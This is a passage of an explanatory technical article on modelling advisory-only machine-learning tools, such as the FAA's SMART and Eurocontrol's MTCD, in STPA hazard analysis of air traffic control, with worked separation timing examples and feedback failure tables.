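# Modeling advisory-only machine-learning tools in STPA of air traffic control

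## STPA and why a tool that only advises is hard to place in it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method, used to work out how a system could cause harm before anything goes wrong. The analyst draws the system as a set of decision-makers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive, then asks when giving or not giving each command would be dangerous. STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2004. Older techniques are mainly used to find parts that could fail, while STAMP also covers accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact badly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has issued guidance on the method. ICAO's *STPA* (2024) presents it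 as suitable for any kind of aviation organisation but gives no precise procedure for quantifying or mitigating the risks it identifies.

Air traffic control fits this kind of diagram well because it is largely people giving instructions and watching the results. An advisory-only tool, meaning software that shows a person alerts, forecasts or recommendations but cannot itself instruct an aircraft, fits less well. Such a tool is learned if its behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules.

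American air traffic management already uses software that makes recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator and air traffic service, runs SMART, which according to the FAA's *SMART One Pager* uses AI to predict traffic flows and possible conflicts and updates its planning recommendations through the day. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reported in September that the FAA had launched an AI system and left the final decision with air traffic controllers. In November, Broderick (2026) reported in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* that an AI-powered system was in use nationwide. SMART provides its shared picture of traffic before flights depart. Learned tools that plan conflict-free paths for aircraft already in the air are further off, and *Solution space path planning*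 (2026), a paper on route-finding algorithms for cruising traffic, says machine-learning methods still have a long way to go before operational use. This is a good time for safety analysts to apply STPA to these tools, since the analysis takes the least effort while the design is still open.

### How air traffic control separates aircraft

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are authorisations or instructions to flight crews, such as permission to climb to a given level. *SERA.8005 Operation of air traffic control service*, a rule from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes this work as a cycle. The air traffic control unit receives information on each aircraft's planned movements and progress, determines where the aircraft are relative to one another, and issues clearances that prevent collisions and keep traffic moving.

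The same rule sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to and including flight level 410, and at 2,000 feet above that. (A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet, measured against a standard air pressure, so flight level 350 is roughly 35,000 feet.) Aircraft closer than this vertically need horizontal separation instead. For aircraft at the same altitude under radar, the FAA's pilot guidance, *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, gives a minimum of 3 miles within 40 miles of the radar antenna and 5 miles beyond that. The distances depend on how well the air traffic controller can see the aircraft. *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures* (Fleming, Leveson and Placke, 2013) explains that the required gaps are often much larger over the oceans, where radar does not reach.

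When an air traffic controller gives a clearance by voice over the radio, the crew reads back the safety-related parts, which always include levels, headings and speeds. The UK CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* requires the controller to listen to this read-back and correct any discrepancy at once.

A clearance sent by datalink arrives as a text message, and the British rule doesn't require pilots to read it back aloud unless the service provider asks them to. American crews answer such a message with WILCO ("will comply") or UNABLE, according to the Air Line Pilots Association's *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*. After pilots have reviewed and accepted a datalinked instruction, they can load it directly into the flight management system, according to the FAA.

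The crew may or may not then comply. The FAA expects pilots to carry out a clearance on receipt, but it also makes them responsible for accepting or refusing it. The pilot-in-command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. A pilot may depart from a clearance in an emergency, or when the on-board collision avoidance system orders a manoeuvre, and must then tell air traffic control as soon as possible.

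### The control loop and the two meanings of "controller"

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out in detail the standard STPA diagram for this kind of arrangement. The air traffic controller is a box at the top, and the flight crew and their aircraft are a box below it. In STPA's terms, the upper box is the controller and the lower box is the controlled process, whose behaviour the controller tries to govern. A downward arrow between them is a control action, here the clearance. An upward arrow is feedback, here the radar position, the read-back or a pilot's report of reaching a level. A message from a neighbouring air traffic control unit about an aircraft that will soon arrive enters from the side on a horizontal arrow as other information, because it is neither a control action nor feedback.

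In an STPA control structure diagram, vertical position represents authority. Air traffic control sits above the flight crew because pilots must generally obey its instructions and cannot give it orders. A pilot who declares an emergency will certainly get a response, but the declaration counts as feedback in STPA. A downward arrow means only that the design provides a way to send a command, not that the command will be obeyed.

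Inside the controller's box, a process model and a control algorithm connect the feedback to the control action. The process model is what the controller believes about the thing it controls and its surroundings. In a person, this is the mental model of where the aircraft are, what they have clearance to do and where they will be in ten minutes. The control algorithm is how the controller turns those beliefs into actions. In a person, this is decision-making, shaped by procedures, training and experience.

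The distinction matters because a sound control algorithm working on a false process model can produce a disastrous command. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Deploying the legs produced spurious sensor signals, which the software registered as a landing, and it cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The rule to shut down after landing was correct, but the software requirements had left out the expected sensor noise.

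In aviation, "controller" usually means the person at the radar screen, but in STPA it means any person, program or organisation that makes decisions to control something, so the flight crew, the autopilot and the manager of an air traffic control centre are controllers too. Fleming and colleagues use both senses in one paper, and the context usually shows which they mean. Context helps less with an advisory-only tool, because the analyst still has to decide whether the tool counts as a controller in STPA's sense. "The controller had an outdated picture of the traffic" might then refer to the person or to the software, and the remedies differ. It is safer to write "air traffic controller" for the person and keep "controller" alone for STPA's meaning.

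### The four steps

STPA starts from losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as death or injury. From these the analyst derives hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The only hazard needed here is that aircraft violate minimum separation, which can happen without a collision. If the minimum is 5 miles and two aircraft pass 4 miles apart at the same level, the hazard has occurred, even though both will very probably land safely. Air traffic control can maintain separation, but once aircraft are within a few hundred metres of each other, whether they collide may depend on luck.

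The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of all the loops. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), a set of tutorial slides, places air traffic control above the flight crew, the crew above the aircraft's automated controllers, and those controllers above the physical process. Every layer except the top and the bottom is both a controller and a controlled process.

The analyst then takes each control action in the diagram and looks for the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. These cases are called unsafe control actions (UCAs), and the analyst inverts each one to get a requirement on the controller's behaviour.

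The last step of STPA is to write loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could arise. Some explain why a controller would issue an unsafe control action. For example, an air traffic controller might clear an aircraft to an occupied level because the display no longer shows the aircraft already there. Others explain how a correct control action could go wrong after the controller issues it. For example, an air traffic controller might give the right clearance, but the crew of another aircraft with a similar call sign acts on it.

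STPA has already been used in air traffic work. Fleming and colleagues applied it to the In-Trail Procedure, which lets an aircraft over the ocean climb or descend through a level that another aircraft occupies nearby. They found nineteen safety requirements that were missing from both official documents on the procedure. STPA's own developers made the comparison, so it isn't neutral, but each omission can be checked. For example, the official analysis assumed that the other aircraft would keep to its flight plan throughout, with no provision for an emergency on board.

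### Four ways a clearance can be unsafe

An invented example shows what the analyst looks for at the UCA step. Aircraft A and B are cruising at flight level 350 on tracks that cross at right angles. Each covers 8 nautical miles a minute and will reach the crossing point in eight minutes. An air traffic controller is watching them without an advisory tool. At *t* minutes before the crossing, the aircraft are 8√2 × *t*, or about 11.3*t*, nautical miles apart. The horizontal separation minimum is 5 nautical miles, so if nobody acts, they lose separation about 27 seconds before the crossing.

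STPA recognises four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- **Not provided.** The air traffic controller gives neither aircraft a new level or heading, and the distance between them falls below 5 miles.
- **Provided.** The air traffic controller clears A to climb to flight level 360 while a third aircraft, C, is cruising at that level 3 miles away. The clearance settles the conflict with B and creates one with C. On an emptier day the same words would be perfectly safe, which is why a UCA always has to state its context. The amount can also be wrong: above flight level 410, a change of 1,000 feet supplies only half the vertical minimum.
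- **Too early, too late or out of order.** The UK CAA requires air traffic control to issue clearances early enough for the aircraft to comply. The FAA asks pilots to fly the last 1,000 feet of a climb at between 500 and 1,500 feet a minute, so a change of one level takes anything from 40 seconds to two minutes. If A starts to climb two minutes before the crossing, at the slowest of those rates, it will have gained less than 800 feet when the horizontal distance drops below 5 miles. An error of order would be to clear A up to flight level 360 first and only then to move C out of it.
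- **Stopped too soon or applied too long.** This applies only to control actions that last. A level clearance is a single message, so the analyst can mark the category as not applicable. An assigned heading does last, because the crew holds it until a further instruction. Suppose the air traffic controller turns A to pass behind B. Sending A back to its route before B has gone by ends the heading too soon, and forgetting about A until it flies into other traffic applies it too long.

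Leveson and Thomas hold that these four categories are provably complete. The line between the last two depends partly on how the analyst models the action. If "turn to this heading" and "resume your route" are modeled as two commands, then holding a heading too long or not long enough becomes an error in the timing of the second command, and the analysis loses nothing.

Safeguards do not remove a UCA from the list. If the air traffic controller stays silent, the collision avoidance equipment aboard A and B might well prevent a collision, but the silence is still a UCA because STPA is a worst-case method.

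### Where advice falls

With an advisory tool added to this scenario, a panel beside the radar display proposes, eight minutes before the crossing, that A climb to flight level 360. The air traffic controller reads the proposal, agrees and speaks the clearance. If C is at that level, the result is exactly the UCA listed above. Nothing that reaches the aircraft shows that the tool proposed the climb. Crews seldom learn the reason for a clearance anyway because, as the FAA notes, air traffic controllers don't have enough time or room on the radio channel to explain.

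An analyst who lists control actions by following the arrows down to the flight crew will find only the clearance, issued by the air traffic controller. The tool does not command aircraft, so the analyst may leave it out of the UCA step. Yet if the air traffic controller consults the tool for each conflict, it may influence every clearance they issue.

STPA's criteria do not make clear whether the tool is a controller or a source of feedback. Leveson and Thomas warn that influencing a component is not the same as controlling it. For example, a high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. They say control involves purposeful decisions towards a goal, and usually supervision and authority as well. The tool has no authority over the air traffic controller, who can ignore it. But unlike a temperature reading, a proposed climb is the result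 of comparing several manoeuvres and selecting one to maintain separation, which is what a control algorithm does. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper on STPA for machine-learning systems, gives an automated warning system for pilots who misjudge distances as an example of an additional controller, even though a warning does not command the pilot.

Leveson and Thomas argue that an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will miss it in the UCA step, but will catch the same problem when searching for loss scenarios that involve missing or delayed feedback. This is reasonable for a mislabeled arrow, but it doesn't help when the tool is missing from the diagram, because then there is no arrow to examine.

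The analyst therefore has to draw the tool in one of three ways. It can be a source of information, whose advisories reach the air traffic controller as feedback or other information. It can be a separate controller, whose advisories count as control actions. Or it can share a box with the air traffic controller, with the two treated as a single controller that issues clearances.

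## Describing the tool before drawing it

The choice between these drawings depends on facts about the tool and its users. An analyst should collect these facts first, because "advisory" covers anything from a flashing symbol on a radar display to a finished message that needs one click to send.

Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD) is a useful case because researchers studied it closely while it was still under evaluation. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, developed it to warn air traffic controllers about aircraft whose paths would later come too close together. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems*, a thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, Daouk (2002) worked out the tool's goals and its users' duties before writing any requirements.

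### Five things to find out

The tool's specification, its users and a few hours in the operations room will usually answer these questions:

- What does the tool show: an alert, a forecast, several ranked options or one proposed clearance?
- Who receives it: the air traffic controller responsible for the sector, a planner or a traffic manager?
- What happens if nobody responds?
- What can the person find out without the tool?
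- How much time remains when the advisory appears?

The form of a tool's output determines how much thinking is left to the air traffic controller. After an alert, the air traffic controller still has to find a solution. A ranked list narrows the search, and a single proposed clearance ends it, usually without showing the rejected alternatives. MTCD produces alerts for predicted conflicts between aircraft, entries into special-use airspace and descents below the lowest usable flight level, and air traffic controllers assess and resolve them. The analyst should also ask what the absence of an alert means. Air traffic controllers can exclude individual flights from MTCD's calculations, so it may mean that two aircraft are safely apart or that somebody excluded one of them earlier.

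The person who sees the advisory may not be the one who talks to the pilots. In the European arrangement that Daouk describes, two people share a sector. The planning air traffic controller mainly handles traffic before and as it enters, and the tactical air traffic controller manages the traffic inside and does most of the talking on the radio. Both have MTCD, but it mostly interests the planner. A warning may therefore have to pass from one to the other before it leads to a clearance, which takes time and gives them a chance to misunderstand each other. Job descriptions don't fully determine who acts on what, because the two share tasks spontaneously and communicate with gestures as much as words.

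If nobody responds to an MTCD alert, the aircraft simply fly on. Other tools might repeat the alert, pass it to a supervisor or remove it from the screen. Daouk recommended that busy air traffic controllers should be able to hide a problem for a while, and that the display should then bring it back automatically. That is sensible, but the analyst needs to know the interval, because a reminder after five minutes is no help with a conflict four minutes away.

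Independent information allows a person to catch a bad advisory. Daouk lists what a planner needs to know, including each aircraft's heading, level, speed and flight plan, the weather, restricted areas and the traffic in neighbouring sectors. For each item, the analyst can note whether the person has a source that the tool does not also use. A radar display and a tool that both take their positions from the same radar tracks count as one source, because an error in a track affects both. The display may also be right while the tool calculates from different data. Daouk wanted redundancy in the automation partly to make sure that the traffic the sensors pick up matches the traffic that reaches the conflict detector.

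MTCD warns of aircraft conflicts up to 20 to 60 minutes ahead. A long warning leaves plenty of time to check it, but also time for other clearances to change the traffic the tool based its calculation on. The analyst should compare the warning time with the time people and aircraft need to respond, which requires a figure for each step from noticing the advisory to completing the manoeuvre.

### Testing the label "advisory-only"

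If the air traffic controller leaves the room just as an advisory appears and an instruction still reaches the crew, the tool isn't advisory-only, whatever its manufacturer calls it. Software that sends the message unless a person objects within 30 seconds fails this test.

Tools that pass can still differ greatly in what they require of the air traffic controller. Suppose a panel proposes that an aircraft descend to flight level 340. In one design, the air traffic controller reads the proposal and speaks the clearance over the radio. Saying the call sign and level aloud, then hearing the crew repeat them, gives the air traffic controller two further chances to notice a mistake. In another design, one click sends the proposal by datalink, and the air traffic controller can click without reading it properly. Crews can load a datalinked clearance straight into the flight management system,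 so a wrong level could get from the tool into the aircraft's computer without anyone having spoken or typed it.

The click also has advantages. Daouk cites the aviation researcher Charles Billings as saying that 73% of the errors that led to incident reports occurred in the transfer of information, and that 85% of those occurred when people passed it on by speech. Datalink prevents mishearing, but it doesn't correct a proposal that was wrong from the start, and it removes some of the occasions when a person would have noticed the error.

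Daouk reproduces a seven-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that separates the two designs. The scale runs from no assistance at level 1 to automation that acts and ignores the human at level 7. At level 2 the automation suggests alternatives. At level 3 it selects one, which matches the tool whose proposals the air traffic controller reads out. At level 4 it also executes the selection if the person approves, which matches the one-click tool. At level 5 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. Level 4 is the highest level that still counts as advisory-only, because no instruction is issued without a human decision. If a tool offers both speech and a click, the analyst should record them as separate ways of issuing a clearance.

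Leveson published a scheme in 1995 that looks at the same matter from the position of the computer in the control loop. Daouk reproduces its four arrangements:

- (a) The computer gives the person information and advice, perhaps by reading sensors directly.
- (b) The computer reads and interprets the sensor data for the person.
- (c) The computer interprets and displays the data and issues commands, while the person makes decisions at varying levels.
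- (d) The computer has complete control of the process, and the person provides advice or high-level direction.

Daouk placed most of the air traffic automation of her time in (a) or (b). The difference between the two matters because a person who sees sensor data only after a computer has interpreted it has little independent information to check the computer against. One-click sending moves a tool towards (c), since the computer writes and transmits the command once the person approves.

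The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its own levels for AI in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. At Level 1, the system assists a person in taking in and analysing information (1A) or in making decisions (1B). At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system also carries out decisions and actions automatically, under the person's direction (2A) or supervision (2B). Level 3 is advanced automation. A conflict alert fits 1A and a proposed clearance fits 1B. A proposal that is sent with one click is close to the border between 1B and 2A, and a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about which level applies.

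These levels apply to functions, and one product may have functions at several levels. A tool might show forecasts for every aircraft, propose flight-level changes for a few of them and send only speed changes by datalink. The analyst should classify each output separately.

### SMART and the question of who decides

The FAA's SMART is clearly advisory-only, but it is hard to establish who acts on its advice. The FAA's one-page description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls the system a planning layer that works alongside the agency's existing systems. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that limited use began around Washington, D.C., on 21 September. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and air traffic controller staffing, so that FAA staff can consider changes to schedules and routes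 hours or days in advance. On 10 November the FAA announced SMART's expansion to all 22 en route centres and said the system had played a part in 180 reroutes. On average, each of those flights was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel.

FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities that handle the traffic. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, and Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reported that local managers then decide whether to act on them. According to an Ars Technica article reposted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), local air traffic controllers make that decision. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART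 AI system*, likewise wrote that the command centre relays the recommendations to air traffic controllers for consideration.

Official statements about final authority do not resolve this. Besides the assurance about final decisions that WFTV reported, the FAA ruled out using SMART to replace air traffic controllers or take over an aircraft in its launch announcement. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was equally firm before the launch in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. These assurances concern whether software will run the airspace, but an analyst needs to know specifically which person at a facility can turn down a reroute.

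Daouk argues that people need authority over the decisions they are responsible for, and that designers should make it as clear as possible who has authority. Suppose a manager accepts a recommendation that sends more flights through a sector. The air traffic controller there is responsible for separating them and still decides every clearance, but may have had no say in how many aircraft arrive. The control structure is different if the air traffic controller can refuse the recommendation.

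In June, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence for both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, the command centre's planned main technology platform. SMART is an enhancement within that platform and will use its data. If staff use the same platform to check a recommendation, they may be relying on the data that produced it rather than on independent information.

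In October more than two dozen members of Congress called on the FAA to suspend the initial rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. Pope noted that the November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. House Democrats separately asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. In a letter that Ortutay and Funk quote, they wrote that frontline safety staff had apparently had little or no input into its development and had received limited training. Training matters because people who don't know what a recommendation is based on will find it hard to tell when to refuse it.

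### Whether advice can be safety-critical

An advisory-only tool still needs a hazard analysis, though a developer may object that a trained person stands between the tool and the aircraft. Daouk defines a system as "safety-critical" if it can contribute to a hazard, which it can do without any catastrophic failure of its own. The tool could contribute by proposing a descent to an occupied level, since the air traffic controller can turn that proposal into a loss of separation with a single instruction. It could also contribute by failing to give an alert if people count on it to find conflicts.

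Designers may intend people to rely on the tool. MTCD's goals included taking over part of the monitoring that keeps aircraft apart, increasing airspace capacity and keeping workload within safe limits as traffic grew. If a sector accepts more traffic because the tool is available, the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes has more aircraft to watch and is a weaker safeguard than when the developer first relied on them.

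Daouk's definition is broad, since almost anything in an operations room could contribute to a hazard. It is best used to decide whether a tool belongs in the analysis, and the amount of effort to spend on that tool should be decided separately. The FAA says that air traffic controllers remain responsible for separation and that SMART helps them with it, so SMART belongs in the analysis. A bad forecast from SMART would have to overload a sector before it led anyone to miss a conflict, and several people could intervene before that happened. A tool that proposes clearances minutes before a conflict deserves closer attention, because only one or two people could catch its error before it affected the aircraft.

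Researchers were analysing advisory tools in this way before Leveson introduced STAMP. *Demonstration of a Safety Analysis on a Complex System* (Leveson, Alfaro and colleagues, 1997) describes work done under a NASA contract on the Center-TRACON Automation System (CTAS), which assisted air traffic controllers with arrivals in the Dallas/Fort Worth area. Because the team regarded safety as a property of the whole system, they analysed the people and procedures along with the software, and they included cognitive psychologists as well as engineers. *A Safety-Centered Approach to Developing New Air Traffic Management Tools* (Galouzeau de Villepin, 2001) built on that experience to analyse MTCD, starting with a list of hazards and a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause a hazard. Both studies come from Leveson's circle and were meant to demonstrate a method. They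 are good evidence that engineers can analyse an advisory tool together with its users, but they don't measure how often such tools cause harm.

### The running example

The following invented case replaces the earlier sketch of two crossing aircraft, and all later steps of the analysis can use it.

Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, both at flight level 350 (FL350) and 450 knots. Their tracks cross, and they would reach the crossing point at the same moment. The separation minima are 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A machine-learning tool predicts that A and B will lose separation in 480 seconds and displays one proposal, "A descend to FL340".

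The air traffic controller responsible for the sector sees the proposal and issues clearances by voice. If nobody responds, the tool sends nothing and the two aircraft fly on into the conflict. Apart from the tool, the controller has the radar display and the flight plans.

Each aircraft covers 0.125 nautical miles a second, so the distance between them shrinks by 0.125 × √2, or about 0.177, nautical miles a second. With *s* seconds left before the loss of separation, they are 5 + 0.177*s* nautical miles apart. When the proposal appears, that is about 90 nautical miles. The descent has to be complete by the time the distance falls to 5 miles, which happens 28 seconds before the crossing. Working backwards from that moment gives the latest time at which each step can start:

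| Step | Time needed | Latest start before loss of separation | Distance between A and B at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller notices and assesses the proposal | 45 s | 140 s | 30 NM |
| Air traffic controller speaks the clearance and hears the read-back | 15 s | 95 s | 22 NM |
| Crew prepares and starts the descent | 20 s | 80 s | 19 NM |
| A descends 1,000 feet | 60 s | 60 s | 16 NM |

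The steps add up to 140 seconds. Advice that appears less than 140 seconds ahead is too late for this manoeuvre, although a turn or a faster descent might still help. At 140 seconds ahead, the two aircraft are still 30 nautical miles apart, six times the minimum, so the situation may not look urgent on a radar display. A proposal that appears 480 seconds ahead leaves 340 seconds to spare.

These figures are assumptions, and an analyst would have to measure them for a real tool. The descent time assumes a rate of 1,000 feet a minute. At 500 feet a minute, the slowest rate that the FAA asks of pilots over the last 1,000 feet, the descent takes twice as long and the limit rises from 140 to 200 seconds. The 45 seconds for noticing and assessing is probably the least certain figure, and it could get worse even when the sector isn't busy. Daouk cites a study by Stager and Hameluck in which 80%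 of errors occurred at average or below-average workload.

A third aircraft, C, is flying west towards A. Flight level 340 is free when the tool makes its proposal, but the air traffic controller may later clear C to it. This would be an ordinary clearance, since westbound aircraft normally cruise at even thousands of feet. If C also flies at 450 knots, the two aircraft approach each other at 900 knots and get 85 nautical miles closer during the 340 spare seconds. A proposal that was sound when it appeared could put A in C's path if the controller acts on it a few minutes later.

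## Drawing the tool as a source of information

The tool in the running example cannot send anything to aircraft A, so an analyst will probably first think of drawing it as a source of information for the air traffic controller. In a control structure, the upward path that carries feedback from the aircraft suits a tool that resembles an instrument. A tool that combines many sources and needs its own box is better placed beside the air traffic controller, where it supplies other information through a horizontal arrow.

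To compare the two drawings, suppose the panel can show both the prediction "Conflict in 480 seconds" and the proposal "A descend to FL340".

### The tool as a feedback channel

This drawing keeps the basic loop between the air traffic controller and the aircraft, but splits the surveillance data into two branches on its way to the air traffic controller. One branch goes through the radar display. The other goes through the tool, which turns positions and speeds into an advisory. The tool is drawn as a sensor, or more exactly as an estimator, software that calculates a quantity nobody measures directly.

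The analyst should take care when drawing the upward paths from the aircraft. If the only path runs through the tool, the diagram implies that the air traffic controller has no other view of the traffic, which is false in the running example. If two unconnected arrows leave the aircraft, the diagram does not show that the radar display and the tool use the same tracks.

Leveson and Thomas usually leave sensors out of the first control structure to keep it simple, and add them when they write loss scenarios. That does no harm with a pressure gauge, but with a learned tool, the analyst could finish the UCA step before the tool appeared in the analysis, so it is better to draw the tool from the start.

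Leveson and Thomas also advise labeling arrows with the information they carry, not with the physical medium or vague words such as "status". "Panel message" names the medium and "advice" is vague, so both are poor labels. Better ones are "predicted loss of separation: aircraft pair and time remaining" and "proposed clearance: aircraft and level". These need separate labels, even if a manufacturer counts them as one output, because either can go wrong without the other.

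The analyst can then check whether the arrows supply enough information. Leveson and Thomas start from a controller's responsibilities, work out what the controller must believe to meet them, and then identify the feedback that would support those beliefs. Here the air traffic controller is responsible for keeping A clear of all other traffic. That requires beliefs about where A and B are now, where they will be in eight minutes, and which levels are free. The radar display supports the first belief and the prediction supports the second. The tool's proposal makes sense only if FL340 is free, but the tool provides no feedback about free levels, so the air traffic controller has to check the radar display and the flight plans.

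### What can go wrong on the upward path

Leveson and Thomas list seven causes of inadequate feedback. The first four explain why feedback never arrives, and the rest explain why it arrives in an inadequate form. All of them can affect the prediction in the running example:

| Cause | Effect on "Conflict in 480 seconds" |
|---|---|
| The sensor sends feedback, but the controller does not receive it | The tool issues the alert, but the panel has frozen |
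| The sensor has its input but sends nothing | The tool receives both tracks but skips the pair because its computer is overloaded |
| No input reaches the sensor | B's track drops out of the tool's data feed |
| The design includes no such feedback | The tool checks only aircraft already in the sector, and B is still outside it |
| The sensor responds correctly, but the controller receives something else | The display attaches the alert to an aircraft with a similar call sign |
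| The sensor responds wrongly | The tool predicts that A and B will pass 7 nautical miles apart |
| The sensor cannot provide what the controller needs | The tool cannot take account of headings that the air traffic controller gives by voice |

A missing alert is worse than a blank instrument because people take the absence of an alert as information. Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, reviewed existing alerting software for a European project on a new machine-learning tool. One product, the Tactical Controller Tool, looks five to eight minutes ahead. They write that an air traffic controller who sees no warning can be assured that no potential conflicts exist at that time. If such a tool misses a conflict between two aircraft, the absence of a warning gives the controller false feedback.

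Hospitals have software with the same weakness. *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs' clinical decision support software, which warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions and recommends treatments. In one scenario, an overloaded server silently skips some checks, so required alerts never appear. In another, the software compares each new medicine with those already in the patient's chart, but not with other medicines in the same order. It therefore gives no alert when an order combines two drugs that should never be taken together, even though it has all the data it needs to detect the conflict. An air traffic tool would have the same flaw if it compared A's descent with the aircraft already at FL340 but not with a clearance that will soon take C there.

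A late prediction can also be wrong. If the message takes 60 seconds to reach the panel and still reads "480 seconds", the true figure is 420. The air traffic controller needs 140 seconds for the descent, so there is still plenty of time, but the controller now overestimates it by a minute. A countdown that runs from the time of the calculation would correct this error, but not errors caused by using old positions in the prediction.

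Feedback can be correct and still mislead. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a wheel sensor that reports zero speed because the wheels have locked, while the aircraft is still moving. Conflict alerts can mislead in a similar way. Humm and Abate note that some versions of Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns up to two minutes ahead, extend each flight path in a straight line. These versions may sound an alarm when one aircraft is climbing towards another, even if the climbing aircraft is about to level off safely below.

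The last group of problems arises after the feedback reaches the person, who may misread, miss or ignore it. In the running example, "480 seconds" could mean the time until the loss of separation or until the tracks cross, which is 28 seconds later. Humm and Abate cite evidence that people under high workload can miss the small blinking tag that Short-Term Conflict Alert puts on the radar display. People also stop paying attention to alerts that rarely matter. In the veterans' hospitals, clinicians overrode 85% of alerts by one count and 92% by another. Thomas and colleagues treat these figures as the share of alerts that were false or needed no action. That goes too far, because the 92% includes informative messages that a clinician closed by clicking "OK", and clinicians may also override alerts that were right. Even so, both figures are far above the 10% at which, according to Thomas and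 colleagues, unnecessary alerts can measurably harm performance.

To search more systematically, an analyst can apply the four UCA categories to the feedback itself. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) does this by defining UCAs as unsafe control actions or feedback, whereas Leveson and Thomas reserve the term for control actions. This takes little extra work and can reveal cases that the list of seven causes does not suggest. For example, an alert could stop too soon. If the predicted distance between A and B hovers around 5 nautical miles, the alert may turn on and off, and the air traffic controller may look at the panel just after it turns off.

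Most of these checks are easy to apply to the proposal "A descend to FL340". It could fail to appear or arrive late, or someone could apply it to the wrong aircraft. The check for wrong feedback is harder to apply because a proposed descent has no true value to compare it with. A reading is wrong when it differs from the thing it measures, and a prediction is wrong when events turn out differently. To establish that a proposed descent is unsafe, or worse than another manoeuvre, the analyst has to judge it as a decision.

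### The tool as an input to the process model

In the other drawing, the analyst takes the tool off the upward path and puts it in a box beside the air traffic controller. Feedback from the aircraft reaches the air traffic controller through the radar display. A horizontal arrow leads from the tool to the air traffic controller's process model, and other arrows show the tool's inputs.

STPA classifies this arrow as "other information," which Leveson and Thomas define only as inputs and outputs that are neither control nor feedback. The category is loose enough that an analyst could put anything awkward in it and not examine it further. The arrow therefore needs a label as specific as any other arrow's.

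The arrow from the tool matters because it ends at the controller, whose beliefs depend on other information as well as feedback (Thomas, 2024). For every message from the tool, the analyst therefore asks which belief it changes and what happens if that belief is false. Leveson and Thomas list four kinds of mental model that a person holds: models of the controlled process, the automation, other controllers and the environment. A conflict tool can affect at least the first three.

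The tool most obviously affects the air traffic controller's beliefs about where aircraft will be. Before "Conflict in 480 seconds" appears, the controller may think that aircraft A and B will pass safely, or may not have considered the pair. A true prediction corrects this, but a false one leads to an unnecessary clearance, which could create a new conflict. If the tool misses a real conflict, the controller's false belief remains.

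The prediction also affects beliefs about other sectors, which its reader may not realise. A prediction of where B will be in eight minutes depends on assumptions about what other air traffic controllers will do with B before then. Suppose B is still in a neighbouring sector, where someone has just told B's crew to slow down. If nobody has entered that instruction into the system, the tool will use the old speed. An air traffic controller who accepts the prediction also accepts an assumption about a colleague's plans without having spoken to them. Thomas (2017) includes missing or wrong communication with another controller among the causes an analyst should look for. For a forecasting tool, that search should cover telephone calls that people stop making because the panel seems to make them unnecessary.

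Controllers form beliefs about the tool's reliability over weeks of use. These beliefs are hard to get right because a tool can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. SafeOPS, the project behind Humm and Abate's report, developed a machine-learning tool that predicts go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off its landing and climbs away. About 90% of the go-arounds that the first version predicted took place, but it predicted only 43% of all go-arounds at one airport and 21% at another.

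Go-arounds are rare, at 35 in every 10,000 approaches. At the first airport, the tool would find about 15 of them and miss 20, with 2 false alarms. An air traffic controller who remembers the alarms would call the tool dependable. But the tool's silence gives the controller little information. It lowers the chance of a go-around on a given approach from 0.35% to 0.20% at the first airport, and only to 0.28% at the second. A controller who took silence to mean that the aircraft would land would nearly always be right, but mainly because go-arounds are rare.

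These results come from an early model in 2022, and the project team expected to improve it. They are still a good reason to record two beliefs about any alerting tool's reliability: how often an alert is right, and how often a real event triggers an alert.

### Why a forecast is not a measurement

Both drawings can make a forecast look like an instrument reading. Humm and Abate distinguish three sources of information that might appear on the same screen. Radar data describes the world as it is, and is wrong only if something malfunctions. A conventional conflict alert calculates what will happen if both aircraft continue as they are. A learned prediction is uncertain even when every part works, so its user must decide whether it is certain enough to act on. Humm and Abate doubt that people can do this quickly from a number, and ask what 80% would mean on a display compared with 85% or 99%.

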